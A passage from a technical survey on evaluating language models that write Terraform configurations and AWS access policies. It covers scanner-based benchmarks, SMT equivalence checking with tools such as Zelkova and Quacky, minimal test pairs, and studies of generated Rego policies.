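IaC-Eval, a benchmark that Kon and colleagues published in 2024, adds a check on whether the file does what the prompt asked. It supplied the 458 tasks that Hase and colleagues used. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) reports that IaC-Eval runs `terraform plan` on a file and then tests the file against rules written in Rego, the language of the policy checker Open Policy Agent. For a task that asks for a private bucket that keeps old versions, the rules might require a bucket,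 a versioning setting and a block on public access. A file with all three would pass, even if it also granted access that nobody requested. If the rules for Acme's task checked only that developers could read the project data, the drifted policy would count as correct.

In *Multi-IaC-Eval*, Davidson, Sun and colleagues (2025) score generated templates on several measures instead of giving a single verdict of correct or incorrect. Each task in their dataset, Multi-IaC-Bench, has a starting template, a requested change and a reference answer. They record whether the model's template passes Checkov and a linter (a checker for errors and poor style), measure how far its text is from the reference, and have a language model judge whether the two match in meaning. Text distance penalises a policy that is equivalent to the reference but worded differently. The judge can in principle recognise the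 equivalence, but only if it understands the policy itself.

When Davidson and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a basic prompt, 17.54% of the Terraform files it wrote passed the linter and 100% passed Checkov. The starting templates probably explain part of the gap, because they had all passed Checkov already and a template that the model changed little would usually still pass.

Vargas and colleagues found the opposite imbalance when models wrote files from scratch. They gave seven models 17 IaC-Eval tasks on storage, encryption keys and networks. Some prompts didn't mention security, some gave general advice, and the most detailed listed the scanners' own rules and the settings each rule requires. A file passed Checkov if it had no failures and passed Trivy if it had no findings of medium severity or above. The study is available as a preprint and as a paper at SBSeg 2026, a Brazilian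 security conference, with the same results in both. The conference version lists the exact models, and the one Vargas and colleagues call Claude Opus 4 was Claude Opus 4.5.

| Model | Valid files, all prompts | Passed Trivy, rules in prompt | Passed Checkov, rules in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 16.4% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.4% | 92.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 79.2% | 1.9% |
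| WizardCoder-33B | 77.8% | 0.8% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and WizardCoder, an older open model, wrote valid files almost equally often, but their Trivy results differed by nearly 80 points. Across configurations, Shaw also found no significant correlation between validity and findings per resource. A valid file can still produce findings because Terraform checks what a file must contain, while many scanner rules concern settings that the file may leave out. For example, Terraform will create a bucket that keeps no logs.

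Attempts at security can make a file invalid. GPT-5.4 sometimes tried to encrypt a log with a key but made the key and the log depend on each other, so Terraform could create neither. Vargas and colleagues consider the intention sound, but the study scanned only valid files, so it didn't scan these.

The low Checkov pass rates are weak evidence of how well models understand access rules. The most common failures in the study were storage buckets without event notifications (583) or without copies in another region (534), followed by networks without traffic logs (229). None of these settings determines who can read a file, so a model could interpret every access policy correctly and still fail Checkov on nearly every bucket it wrote.

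None of these scanner studies covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, the strongest models in the Cedar tests by Zhou and colleagues. Newer models may well produce cleaner files, but these would be just as hard to interpret.

### Learning the scanner's rules

Scanner rules are public, and many of them only test whether a particular setting is present. A model can therefore learn to satisfy them as it learns any other pattern. When the prompts in the study by Vargas and colleagues didn't mention security, four of Claude Opus 4.5's files passed Trivy and none passed Checkov. When the prompts listed the rules and the required settings, 124 of its 134 files passed Trivy and 31 passed Checkov. This shows that the model can follow a checklist, but doing so doesn't require knowing what each setting prevents. GPT-5.4 did worse with the full list than with general advice, with 24 Trivy passes instead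 of 51.

Showing a model its scanner results can also raise its scanner score without making the file match the request better. Davidson and colleagues returned error messages to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and let it try again, with a prompt that included a worked correction for buckets that store logs. The share of its CloudFormation templates that passed Checkov rose from 51% to 99%, but their score for matching the reference, given by another language model, fell from 2.40 to 2.23. That fall is small, but there is no sign that the templates became more faithful.

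Training on security labels raises the same question. In *GENSIAC*, Li, Grella and colleagues (2025) trained models to report nine kinds of weakness, including passwords written into the file and services open to every address. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of real weaknesses found. A perfect score is 1. With the training, CodeLlama's F1 rose from about 0.3 to 0.77 for writing scripts and 0.86 for inspecting them. GPT-4, without the training, scored 0.55 for writing and 0.59 for inspecting.

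The test covered the same nine kinds of weakness as the training. To build it, Li and colleagues took scripts that a scanner called GLITCH had flagged and removed the false alarms by hand, leaving 229 weaknesses in 148 scripts. The hand check matters because GLITCH can mistake a string of zeros for the address 0.0.0.0. But the check couldn't add weaknesses that GLITCH had missed, so the score largely measures agreement with GLITCH's corrected output. Li and colleagues also examined how well the training carries over to other configuration languages. This is a fair test of whether a model has memorised one syntax, but it covers the same nine kinds of weakness.

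A model can also give a plausible warning for a false reason. In one example from Li and colleagues, CodeLlama flagged a directory with the permission code 0755 as writable by any user. In fact, 0755 lets everyone read the directory but only its owner write to it. Li and colleagues list the case among weaknesses that existing scanners overlook, because they consider the setting too permissive. A score that counts only whether the model raised a warning would give CodeLlama full credit.

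Jana, Davidson and colleagues (2026), in *TerraFormer*, come closer to testing a model on rules outside its training. They first trained Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, to reproduce verified configurations, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training favours those with the highest reward. The reward r for a configuration was

- **r = 0** if it was invalid,
- **r = 0.5** if it was valid but `terraform plan` failed,
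- **r = 1 + (task rules passed ÷ total task rules)** if the plan succeeded.

The task rules were Rego checks on what the prompt asked for. Checkov played no part in the reward, and Jana and colleagues used it only to evaluate the finished model. These are the results on their own test set, for the 14-billion-parameter version and two untrained models:

| Model | Plan succeeded | Task rules passed in full | Checkov checks passed |
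|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, before training | 30.54% | 6.39% | 48.24% |
| The same model, after training | 70.17% | 18.04% | 66.98% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.69% | 16.90% | 55.49% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.11% | 2.70% | 65.68% |

The trained model improved by almost 19 points on a checker that was not used to reward it during training. This is better evidence of general learning than a high score on the nine kinds of security weakness in GenSIaC. But just over half of the gain came from the first stage of training, when the model learned to reproduce configurations that a stronger model had often repaired, and it may have picked up safe-looking settings from them. Mistral 7B's result is another reason for caution, because it passed nearly as many Checkov checks as the trained model while meeting the requirements of fewer than 3% of the tasks.

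A stronger test would be to train a model with feedback from some rules and check whether its new files also comply with rules withheld from training. The withheld rules have to differ in substance from the others. If training penalises opening port 22 to the internet, a model needs to generalise only slightly to keep port 3389, used for Windows remote desktops, closed too. Taking the withheld rules from another scanner doesn't guarantee that they are independent, because scanner rules commonly follow the same published recommendations, the CIS Benchmarks. In the study by Vargas and colleagues, every file that was generated from the detailed prompts and passed Checkov also passed Trivy.

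A model may also have read existing rules in its original training data, so a rule invented for the test would be better. For example, the prompt could state that developers must never read salary data, explain that Acme keeps salaries in `project-payroll`, and ask for a policy on project files. To comply, the model would have to recognise that `project-*` includes the payroll folder. If it succeeded on many invented rules and folder layouts, it would be hard to attribute that to memory of published rules. The tester would still need some cases where the broad pattern is harmless, as in minimal pairs, to check that the model wasn't simply avoiding wildcards.

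### The case for scanners

There is a good case for using scanners as safety tools. Anyone can run one on thousands of files with little effort, without knowing what a particular company intended, and the same version applies the same rules to each file. People are less consistent. When Shaw asked three cloud-security practitioners whether a sample of the benchmark's tasks posed a meaningful security decision, their agreement was barely above chance (0.059 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

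Scanners also catch serious faults. In Shaw's study, Trivy and KICS assigned severities to 24,786 findings and rated 4,503 of them high or critical. A scanner can flag a setting that opens a database to the whole internet before anyone deploys the file. Models can often use the scanner's report to fix their configurations. In the study by Vargas and colleagues, GPT-5.4 raised its Trivy pass rate from 17.7% to 61.4% after seeing its scanner results.

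Repeatable results can still be wrong. Shaw describes a bug that made one scanner's findings read as zero for ten of the twelve model configurations, without any error message. Anyone who reports clean scans should first confirm that the scanner read the files and found resources in them.

A scanner finding can be better evidence of whether a model understands a security rule than a clean scan, provided that the tester compares the finding with the request. The partial checks that Masood and Nofal describe never reject a correct output, but scanner rules sometimes do. For example, a scanner may flag a publicly readable bucket that a public website needs. If the prompt asked for a private bucket and the model made it public, the finding is good evidence that the model failed to apply the rule. A clean scan would show only that the model avoided the faults the scanner checks for.

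## Checking whether two policies allow the same requests

A scanner passes both versions of Acme's policy because it doesn't determine which requests they allow. A stricter test compares the generated policy with a reference policy that does what the author meant, and searches for any request that one allows and the other denies. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which handles formulas over text and numbers, can do this without trying requests one at a time, and can give an example of any difference it finds. According to *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026), researchers have checked access policies in roughly this way for two decades.

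### From policy to formula

Engineers at Amazon published an encoding for AWS policies in 2018. As Backes, Bolignano and colleagues explain in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, a request becomes a handful of variables: the principal, the action, the resource and any values that conditions test. Each statement becomes a list of constraints on those variables, all of which must hold. If a field lists several values, any one of them will do. With the resource names shortened, Acme's intended policy is:

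```text
intended =
      principal = "developers"
  and action = "s3:GetObject"
  and resource begins with "acme/project-data/"
  and the request has a source address
  and the first 24 bits of the address match 203.0.113.0
```

The drifted policy has the same formula except for the third constraint, which becomes `resource begins with "acme/project-"`.

For a policy with several statements, let A₁ to Aₘ be the formulas for its Allow statements and D₁ to Dₙ those for its Deny statements. The formula for the whole policy is

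**⟦P⟧ = (A₁ ∨ … ∨ Aₘ) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ … ∨ Dₙ)**

Its solutions are exactly the requests in Allow(P), the set defined earlier.

The encoding turns the wildcard pattern `ab*bc` into "begins with ab and ends with bc". It also has to exclude the string abc, which meets both conditions because its b counts toward both, but doesn't match the pattern. For question marks and for patterns with more than two asterisks, Backes and colleagues use regular expressions, because a list of required pieces doesn't fix their order.

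Requiring a request to have a source address also matters. Backes and colleagues give two policies for a message queue that differ in one operator. The first accepts messages only from a named topic. The second checks the topic only if the request includes one, so anyone who leaves it out can write to the queue.

### Finding a request that separates two policies

The comparison takes two tests. One looks for a request that the intended policy allows and the drifted one doesn't:

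**⟦intended⟧ ∧ ¬⟦drifted⟧**

Such a request would have to satisfy all five constraints of the intended policy and break at least one constraint of the drifted policy. Four of the constraints are identical in both policies, so the request could only break the one on the resource. Its path would have to begin with "acme/project-data/" but not with "acme/project-", which is impossible. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, so the drifted policy allows every request that the intended policy allows.

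The other test reverses the roles:

**⟦drifted⟧ ∧ ¬⟦intended⟧**

Now the path must begin with "acme/project-" but not with "acme/project-data/". Many strings do, and one solution is:

```text
principal = developers
action    = s3:GetObject
resource  = acme/project-payroll/salaries.csv
address   = 203.0.113.40
```

This request is a witness to the difference, and anyone can confirm it by reading the two policies. But the solver has no information about Acme's folders, so it could also return `acme/project-x`, which isn't the path of any file. To get a useful witness, the tester can add a constraint that the path begins with "acme/project-payroll/" or appears in a list of the bucket's real files.

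The same two tests can prove that differently worded policies are equivalent. Acme's alternative version, described earlier, drops the address condition from the Allow and adds a Deny on the same reads from outside the company network. Let *reads* stand for the first three constraints of the intended policy, and let *outside* mean that the request has no source address or has one outside 203.0.113.0/24. The alternative is then

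reads ∧ ¬(reads ∧ outside) = reads ∧ ¬outside,

which is the intended policy again, so both tests are unsatisfiable. This result depends on how the encoding handles a missing address. In AWS, a negated condition is true when the value is missing, so the Deny applies. An encoder that treated the condition as false would report a difference that doesn't exist.

The two tests have four possible outcomes. Here they are for four policies that a model might write for Acme:

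| Generated policy | Allows something the intended policy denies | Denies something the intended policy allows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow without the address condition, plus a Deny outside the network | No | No | Equivalent |
| `project-*` instead of `project-data/*` | Yes | No | More permissive |
| `project-data/reports/*` instead of `project-data/*` | No | Yes | Less permissive |
| `project-*`, but only from 203.0.113.0/25 | Yes | Yes | Incomparable |

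The third policy exposes no data, but it stops some developers from working. The fourth exposes the payroll folder to half of the company network and locks the other half out of the project data. A single label of "not equivalent" would hide these differences.

Vatsa and colleagues ran the comparison on 546 pairs of an AWS policy and a mutant of it. The mutant was more permissive in 302 pairs, less permissive in 48, incomparable in 44 and equivalent in 126. The solver timed out on the other 26. Most of the mutations were designed to widen access, so the proportions aren't typical of real mistakes. But in the 126 equivalent pairs, the policies allowed the same requests even though their text differed, so comparing the text alone would be a poor way to mark a model's policy.

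### Zelkova

Backes and colleagues built Zelkova on this encoding, and AWS uses it in many of its services. Given two policies, Zelkova reports one of the four outcomes, or "unknown" if a policy contains something it can't handle or the solvers take too long. In 2018, it ran between a few million and tens of millions of times a day, and it answered 99% of a random sample of one million questions within 160 milliseconds.

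Some patterns are still hard to compare. Two general-purpose solvers, Z3 and CVC4, failed to determine whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. None does, because the first asterisk in the second pattern can also match the extra b. Amazon wrote an extension of Z3 for such cases. Zelkova runs all three solvers at once and uses the first answer.

Zelkova can also check a policy against a limit instead of a complete reference. The user writes the limit as another policy, and Zelkova tests whether the policy under review allows anything beyond it. For example, Acme could write a limit that allows every request except a developer's read under `project-payroll/`. The intended policy stays within that limit but the drifted one doesn't, so this check would catch the error that a check for public access misses.

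The version of Zelkova that Backes and colleagues described returned only a verdict, not a specific request on which the two policies differ, which they listed as future work. Someone testing a model also needs that request to tell whether the disagreement is a real exposure or a mistake in the reference policy.

*Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk about an independent, simplified version of Zelkova, argues that formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for AWS policies. That may be right for an administrator worried about a few sensitive files, who can try requests for those files directly. But someone testing a model usually doesn't know where the error will be, so a short list of requests can easily miss it.

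### Counting the difference

An equivalence test gives the same result whether a policy exposes one extra file or a million. Quacky, an open-source tool for AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud policies, counts the extra requests. *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) describes its method, model counting. A "model" here is a solution of a formula, not a language model. A counting program turns the formula into an automaton, a diagram of states in which each path to an accepting state represents one solution, and then counts the paths. Because an asterisk can match text of any length, the count needs a maximum length, which was 100 characters in most of the paper's AWS experiments.

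In a small example, a policy allows two actions on the resources `foo*` and `bar`. If the asterisk can match at most two characters, and each character has 256 possible values, the number of allowed requests is

2 × (1 + 256 + 256² + 1) = 131,588.

Quacky counted the solutions within a second. When Eiers and colleagues used Z3 to find them one at a time, it had produced 3,446 after 20 minutes. Z3 is still useful for finding a single example, because it can take the same formula and return one allowed request, as Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022) explain in *Quacky*, a shorter paper on the tool itself.

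Counts are most useful when the administrator knows roughly what number to expect. One policy from an AWS forum restricts access to a bucket with a three-entry list of user identifiers. Quacky counted about 84 billion identifiers that match the list, because one entry ends in an asterisk. Without that entry, the count is two. The number of entities with access also matters in deciding whether a policy is public. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that AWS checks whether a policy grants access beyond a limited number of trusted entities, such as accounts, networks or users. Treating each internet address as a separate entity can make a policy look public when it isn't.

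But the size of a difference is a poor measure of how serious it is. With 256 possible characters, Acme's drifted policy allows about 256⁵ (roughly a trillion) times as many paths as the intended one, because the intended policy also fixes the five characters in "data/". Nearly all of those paths name no file, and if nothing else in the bucket began with "project-", the error would expose nothing for now. If a model instead wrote the intended policy correctly but added one more resource, `acme/project-payroll/salaries.csv`, the policy would allow only one extra path, but every developer on the company network could read the salaries.

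Something similar happened at AWS in December 2021, when it widened a policy that its automated support systems use. The change inadvertently included GetObject, the permission to read stored files. A bot published the change, users raised concerns, and AWS removed the permission. Eiers and colleagues counted the requests allowed by simplified versions of the policy:

| Version | Actions allowed | Requests allowed |
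|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 24 | 4.09 × 10¹³⁸ |
| After the change, with GetObject | 47 | 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| Corrected, without GetObject | 46 | 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ |

They describe the effect of GetObject as almost an order of magnitude, but their own figures show an increase of about a quarter. The additions that AWS kept multiplied the count by more than 10⁶⁶. GetObject caused the alarm but accounted for a tiny part of the growth, so someone who looked only at the counts would have worried about the wrong actions.

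Eiers and colleagues note that a user who knows which resources exist can add them as a constraint, so that Quacky counts only requests for those resources. This would exclude paths that don't correspond to any file, but a lunch menu and a salary list would still count equally. To grade faults by severity, the tester has to specify which resources are sensitive and test those separately.

### An early test of GPT-4

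In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) used Quacky to grade policies that GPT-4 wrote without worked examples. They specified the policies in three ways.

In one experiment, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers prompted GPT-4 to write policies from lists of individual requests to allow or deny. They generated 100 lists by combining storage actions with invented paths, each with 30 to 150 requests to allow and 5 to 20 to deny. GPT-4's policies were all syntactically valid and gave the right decision for an average of 83.82% of the listed requests. It did worse on long and varied lists.

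That average is less impressive than it looks because most of the requests should be allowed. At the midpoints of the two ranges, a policy that allowed everything would score about 88%. The score also covers only the requests on the list, so the drifted policy would score 100% on a list that contained only reads under `project-data/`.

The other two experiments used 47 reference policies and the full equivalence test. Forty came from AWS user forums, by way of Quacky's collection, and the researchers wrote seven more. For each policy, a software engineer wrote a loose description in prose and a precise one in a structured notation modelled on the database language SQL. One published pair reads:

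- **Prose:** "Requests by Alice to read objects in the public bucket should be allowed."
- **Structured:** `ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/`

Given the prose, GPT-4 usually wrote a policy that was incomparable with the reference. After inspecting the results, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers concluded that imprecise descriptions had led to policies that were too broad. Breadth can't be the whole explanation, because an incomparable policy also denies something that the reference allows. Missing names may explain part of it. The sentence about Alice doesn't give the bucket's name, so GPT-4 could understand the rule and still produce an incomparable policy by calling the bucket "public" instead of "public-bucket".

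GPT-4 wrote a more precise policy in most cases when given the structured notation, which fits the partial competence view. But the structured version changed the format as well as adding facts, and each of its lines corresponds closely to a policy statement, so a model that had learned to match the two forms could also do well. Testing GPT-4 on prose with the same names and limits would help separate the two explanations.

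This early result comes from a single 2023 model. Researchers have since run related tests on newer models, including the round-trip experiment by Vatsa and colleagues and the Cedar tests of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 by Zhou and colleagues, but those tests addressed different questions.

### Problems with the reference

Most of the 47 reference policies came from people who had posted them to get feedback or help with a problem. A reference may therefore contain the mistake that prompted the post, and a model would have to reproduce it to be marked correct. Some forum policies don't allow any requests. One, for example, lets everyone read a bucket and then denies everyone the same reads. In the collection of 587 policies that Quacky's developers built from forum posts and mutants, Vatsa and colleagues found 41 that allowed no requests. If an engineer described the apparent purpose of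 such a policy and a model wrote one that achieved it, the equivalence test would mark the model's policy wrong.

Testers can check the reference with the same tools. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* uses a solver to look for requests that a policy grants despite a prohibition derived from the policy's prose. Few people can write a formal specification, so another approach is to have them review one. SoS-VO's *Access Control Verification for Everyone* describes how IAM Access Analyzer works out properties of a customer's existing policies and lets the customer identify which of those properties they intended. A tester could likewise approve or reject a summary of what a reference allows before giving any model the task.

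Even a sound reference is too strict when the request is vague. If Acme asks only for a policy that "lets developers read project files", one model might include the address restriction and another might leave it out. Both policies would be reasonable, but at most one could be equivalent to the reference. AutoCedar's floor F (what the policy must allow) and ceiling C (what it may allow) are a better standard. The tester checks that ⟦F⟧ ∧ ¬⟦P⟧ and ⟦P⟧ ∧ ¬⟦C⟧ are both unsatisfiable. Acme's floor could be reads of the project data from the company network, and its ceiling the same reads from anywhere. Both reasonable policies would pass and the drifted one would fail.

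### What the encoding leaves out

Two policies can allow the same requests on their own but different requests when combined with other policies, as Acme's intended policy and its alternative with the Deny do. To compare the two in context, the tester would encode all the policies that apply, pool their Allow statements and Deny statements separately, and repeat the tests with each version in place. The result would hold only for that set of policies.

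Some dangers arise from the combined effect of several requests that AWS has granted. Ceragioli and colleagues model a smart building in which badge readers, locks and light bulbs communicate through a shared message service. If one device can send messages to a second and the second can send them to a third, the first may be able to influence the third even though no policy connects them directly. An equivalence test would show that each generated policy matches its reference, but not that the references together permit this chain. Ceragioli and colleagues use a solver to build a graph of the possible messages, then search it for unwanted routes.

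An encoding can also include requests that could never occur, such as a request to list a bucket's contents that names a file in the bucket as its resource. Quacky can exclude these by adding constraints on which actions go with which resources. Without the constraints, a solver would report a difference between two policies that differ only on impossible requests. In the study by Eiers and colleagues, one of the 41 forum policies allowed some requests without the constraints and none with them. The constraints covered three AWS services in that study and raised the average analysis time for one of them, EC2, from 0.65 to 10.11 seconds.

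The length limit on counts can cause the opposite error. If two policies differ only on paths longer than 100 characters, the count of differing requests is zero even though the policies aren't equivalent. The tester should therefore use a test without a length limit to decide equivalence, and use the count only to measure the difference. When a solver times out or can't encode a condition, the tester should report the case as undecided, because counting it as a failure would penalise the language model for the solver's limits.

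## Test pairs that look alike and differ in security

The imitation and partial competence views differ on whether a model can tell a secure configuration from an insecure one that looks almost the same. Testers can check this with minimal pairs, two configurations that differ only in what makes one secure and the other insecure. Researchers already test models this way on ordinary program code, usually by pairing a vulnerable function with its repaired version.

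### Building a pair

The tester starts from a rule and states it in the prompt, for example "Developers may read every project file except those under project-payroll/." A policy that follows this rule needs two statements. One allows developers to read `acme/project-*`, and the other is a Deny:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Principal": { "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/developers" },
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
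  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::acme/project-payroll/*"
}
```

To make the insecure member, the tester changes one character of the last field:

```json
"Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::acme/project-payroll/?"
```

A question mark matches exactly one character, so this Deny covers a file named `a` but not `salaries.csv`, which developers can now read. Both policies are valid, have the same length and words, and appear to protect the payroll folder.

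The edit should change only one thing. Pairs made from real repairs often break this rule. *ObliVul* (2026), a study of vulnerability detection, explains that if a repair alters several statements, a model may change its verdict because of an alteration unrelated to the flaw.

Next, the tester confirms that the edit changed which answer is correct. For the payroll pair, a solver finds that the second policy is more permissive and can give a developer's read of `acme/project-payroll/salaries.csv` as an example. This step catches edits that look dangerous but have no effect. If the Allow had covered only `project-data/*`, AWS would have denied the payroll reads by default, and changing the Deny would have made no difference. The tester can also deploy both policies in a trial account and attempt the read. Pairs made from repairs need the same check, because a repair can fail. *Vul-RAG* (2024),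 which introduced a set of such pairs called PairVul, included a check that the repaired code was safe.

A model might still pass the payroll pair just by treating question marks as unsafe, since they are unusual in policies. A second pair, in which the question mark is the safe choice, would catch this. Suppose Acme publishes quarterly summaries as `acme/reports/1` to `acme/reports/4` and keeps drafts under longer names in the same folder. An Allow on `acme/reports/?` is correct, while an Allow on `acme/reports/*` exposes the drafts. A model that treats question marks as unsafe would get both policies wrong.

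Network rules offer pairs of the same kind. The earlier AWS network filter, which should admit staff over SSH and keep guests out, becomes one with new rule numbers:

```text
rule 200   allow   SSH   from 10.0.0.0/8
rule 100   deny    SSH   from 10.0.5.0/24
```

These rules are secure because rule 100 applies first, even though it is written second. Changing 100 to 300 makes them insecure. The two versions differ for exactly the 256 guest addresses, and a tester can confirm the difference by trying to connect from one of them.

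Wrong answers to this pair can also show how a model misreads the rules. A model that applies the rules from the top of the page down will call both versions insecure. One that lets a deny override every allow, as in an access policy, will call both secure. If the two lines are swapped on the page, a model that reads from the top down will also call both versions secure, so the tester should use both layouts.

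### Length and vocabulary

Neither pair can be solved by comparing lengths, but many published pairs can. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, collected 5,705 pairs of C and C++ functions. In the sample they analysed, the repaired function was longer in 87.5% of pairs, because repairs usually add a check. Always picking the shorter function as the vulnerable one would beat most detectors.

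Access policies carry the same risk, because Conditions, Deny statements and narrower paths (`project-data/*` instead of `project-*`) all make a policy longer. A tester can choose edits that keep the length constant, or include pairs in which the secure policy is shorter, for example because the insecure one has an extra Allow statement.

Word frequencies can also reveal which function is vulnerable. On pairs of nearly equal length, a simple classifier that used only the frequency of each code token ranked the vulnerable function above its repair 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Before testing any language model, the tester should run a similar classifier on the configurations. If it does better than chance on pairs it hasn't seen, the pairs still contain surface clues.

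Testers should then give the model each version in a separate conversation, with the same prompt. If both versions appear together, the model can compare them, find the edited character and guess which version is worse without working out what either one permits.

### Scoring both members together

A model that calls every configuration insecure gets the insecure member of each pair right and the secure one wrong. It scores 50% if each item is graded separately, but zero if it must get both right to earn credit.

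Cichoń and Dmitruk work this out for any model that ignores what it reads and flags each item with a fixed probability *p*. Their four outcomes have these probabilities:

- **both flagged:** p²
- **both cleared:** (1 − p)²
- **both right:** p(1 − p)
- **both wrong, or reversed:** p(1 − p)

On a balanced set, such a model's F1 is 2p / (1 + 2p), because half of its warnings are correct and it catches a share *p* of the real flaws. Here are the scores for three ways of answering without reading:

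| Strategy | Single items right | F1 | Pairs right | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "insecure" | 50% | 0.67 | 0% | 0% |
| Always "secure" | 50% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 0.50 | 25% | 25% |

The share of correct pairs isn't enough on its own, because the coin can get some pairs right by chance. Cichoń and Dmitruk subtract the reversed pairs from the correct ones to get a net score, which for the coin is zero on average at every value of *p*.

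They tested 68 models. These are four of the results on 1,000 pairs:

| Model | F1 | Both flagged | Pairs right | Pairs reversed | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.672 | 81.9% | 11.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.667 | 53.0% | 25.4% | 3.7% | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.628 | 53.3% | 17.7% | 1.9% | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.590 | 44.3% | 20.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 of the four and the fewest correct pairs, because it flagged both functions in most pairs. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got more pairs right than Claude Opus 4.8 but reversed about six times as many as Opus did. For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

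These results fit the imitation view. In 64 of the 68 models, the two verdicts on a pair matched more often than they would if the model had judged each function independently. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the text common to both functions determines the verdict. *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (2025) reports that models tend to over-analyse the check that a repair adds and report problems with it that aren't real, which may explain the false alarms.

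But some of these pairs may be impossible for anyone to judge, since a function can be vulnerable only because of the code that calls it, which the model didn't see. Cichoń and Dmitruk had no human scores for comparison. Missing context doesn't explain every failure, though. On pairs of similar length, a probe on the models' activations ranked the vulnerable function higher in a median of 78% of cases. That figure fell to 55% where the repair had removed code, so the probe was mostly detecting added code. Configuration pairs can avoid the problem of missing context because the prompt can include the rule, the whole policy and any relevant folder names.

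### Policies that must fire once and stay silent once

Pairs can also test security rules that a model writes. In *Avaliação simétrica de detecção e over-blocking na geração de políticas OPA/Rego*, presented at the student workshop of SBSeg 2026, Rodrigues, Santin and colleagues had models write Rego policies to inspect a Terraform plan. A policy should report a violation on a vulnerable plan but not on a copy with the target fault corrected.

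Their measure, strict pass@1, is the share of attempts that do both and also pass a static check of syntax and types. A policy that blocks everything scores zero, however many faults it detects.

Rodrigues and colleagues built 30 scenarios, ranging from single settings on buckets and servers to networks that verify every connection. Most twins differ from the vulnerable plan in one setting. Three needed supporting resources, such as a place to store newly enabled traffic logs, so they differ in up to eight settings.

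Five models attempted each scenario three times under each of two prompts, for a total of 900 runs. The direct prompt asked for a policy straight away. The self-criticism prompt had the model first act as a security auditor and list the plan's vulnerabilities, then write a policy taking that list into account. If the policy failed the static check, the model received the error and could try again, up to five times.

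| Model | Detection, direct | Detection, self-criticism | Strict pass@1, direct | Strict pass@1, self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | 85.6% | 92.2% | 28.9% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 82.2% | 93.3% | 16.7% | 22.2% |
| deepseek-reasoner | 83.3% | 93.3% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| qwen3.6-plus | 95.6% | 98.9% | 25.6% | 7.8% |
| qwen2.5-coder:7b | 21.1% | 24.4% | 10.0% | 4.4% |

Self-criticism raised detection for every model and lowered strict success for every model except o3-mini. Only gpt-4o's fall in strict success was statistically conclusive. The other differences, including all the gains in detection, involved too few changed scenarios to rule out chance. If a scenario counts as solved when at least two of its three attempts succeeded, gpt-4o solved nine scenarios with the direct prompt and none with self-criticism. If the prompts made no difference, the chance of all nine changes going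 the same way would be 2 × 0.5⁹, or about 0.004.

One scenario shows how the fall happened. The target fault was a bucket with versioning suspended, so it no longer kept old copies of files. With the direct prompt, gpt-4o wrote two rules, both about versioning, but called a helper rule as if it were a function, and the static check rejected the policy. Removing the argument from that call should have made the policy work on both plans. With self-criticism, gpt-4o wrote a valid policy with nine rules, which also required tags, encryption, access logs and other settings. This policy flagged the vulnerable plan but also blocked the corrected one, for reasons unrelated to versioning.

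So strict pass@1 can penalise a model for a small programming error even when its approach was right, or for doing what the prompt encouraged. As Rodrigues and colleagues describe them, the prompts supplied the plan but didn't name the target fault, and the auditor's prompt invited a long list. Gpt-4o's 0% is better evidence about this way of producing policies than about whether gpt-4o can recognise that versioning is on.

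Each twin keeps any other faults the original plan had, so a policy may block it because of a real fault. For 25 of the 30 scenarios, Rodrigues and colleagues also built a version in which Checkov finds no faults. With self-criticism, gpt-4o's policies blocked every twin they could be run on and 95.7% of these clean plans. With the direct prompt, they blocked 63.7% of the twins and 71.2% of the clean plans. Leftover faults of the kind Checkov detects therefore can't explain most of the blocking.

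Another possible cause is the nine-rule policy itself. Its encryption rule checks for a setting inside the bucket's own entry in the plan, but Terraform can declare encryption in a separate entry, as these plans do for versioning. The rule would then report encryption as missing from a bucket that has it.

The complaint weakens the statistical case. When Rodrigues and colleagues replaced the twins with the clean plans, gpt-4o's success fell from 20.0% to 3.3%, with a p-value of 0.0625, just above the usual threshold for significance. Those percentages are six and one of 30 scenarios, so the five without a clean plan seem to count as failures under both prompts. The study provides good evidence that blocking rates are high, but the claim that self-criticism makes them worse depends more on the choice of safe plan.

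Surprisingly, the simplest scenarios, which involved single settings, produced almost no strict successes. With the direct prompt, the five models together achieved strict success in 3.3% of attempts on these scenarios, compared with 43.3% on the middle group of firewall rules, access policies and private networks. The prompts for the simplest group lacked a template for the form of a rule, which the prompts for the middle and hardest groups included. The missing template can't fully explain the low success rate, because with self-criticism 89.3% of policies in the simplest group passed the static check but only 4.7% achieved strict success.

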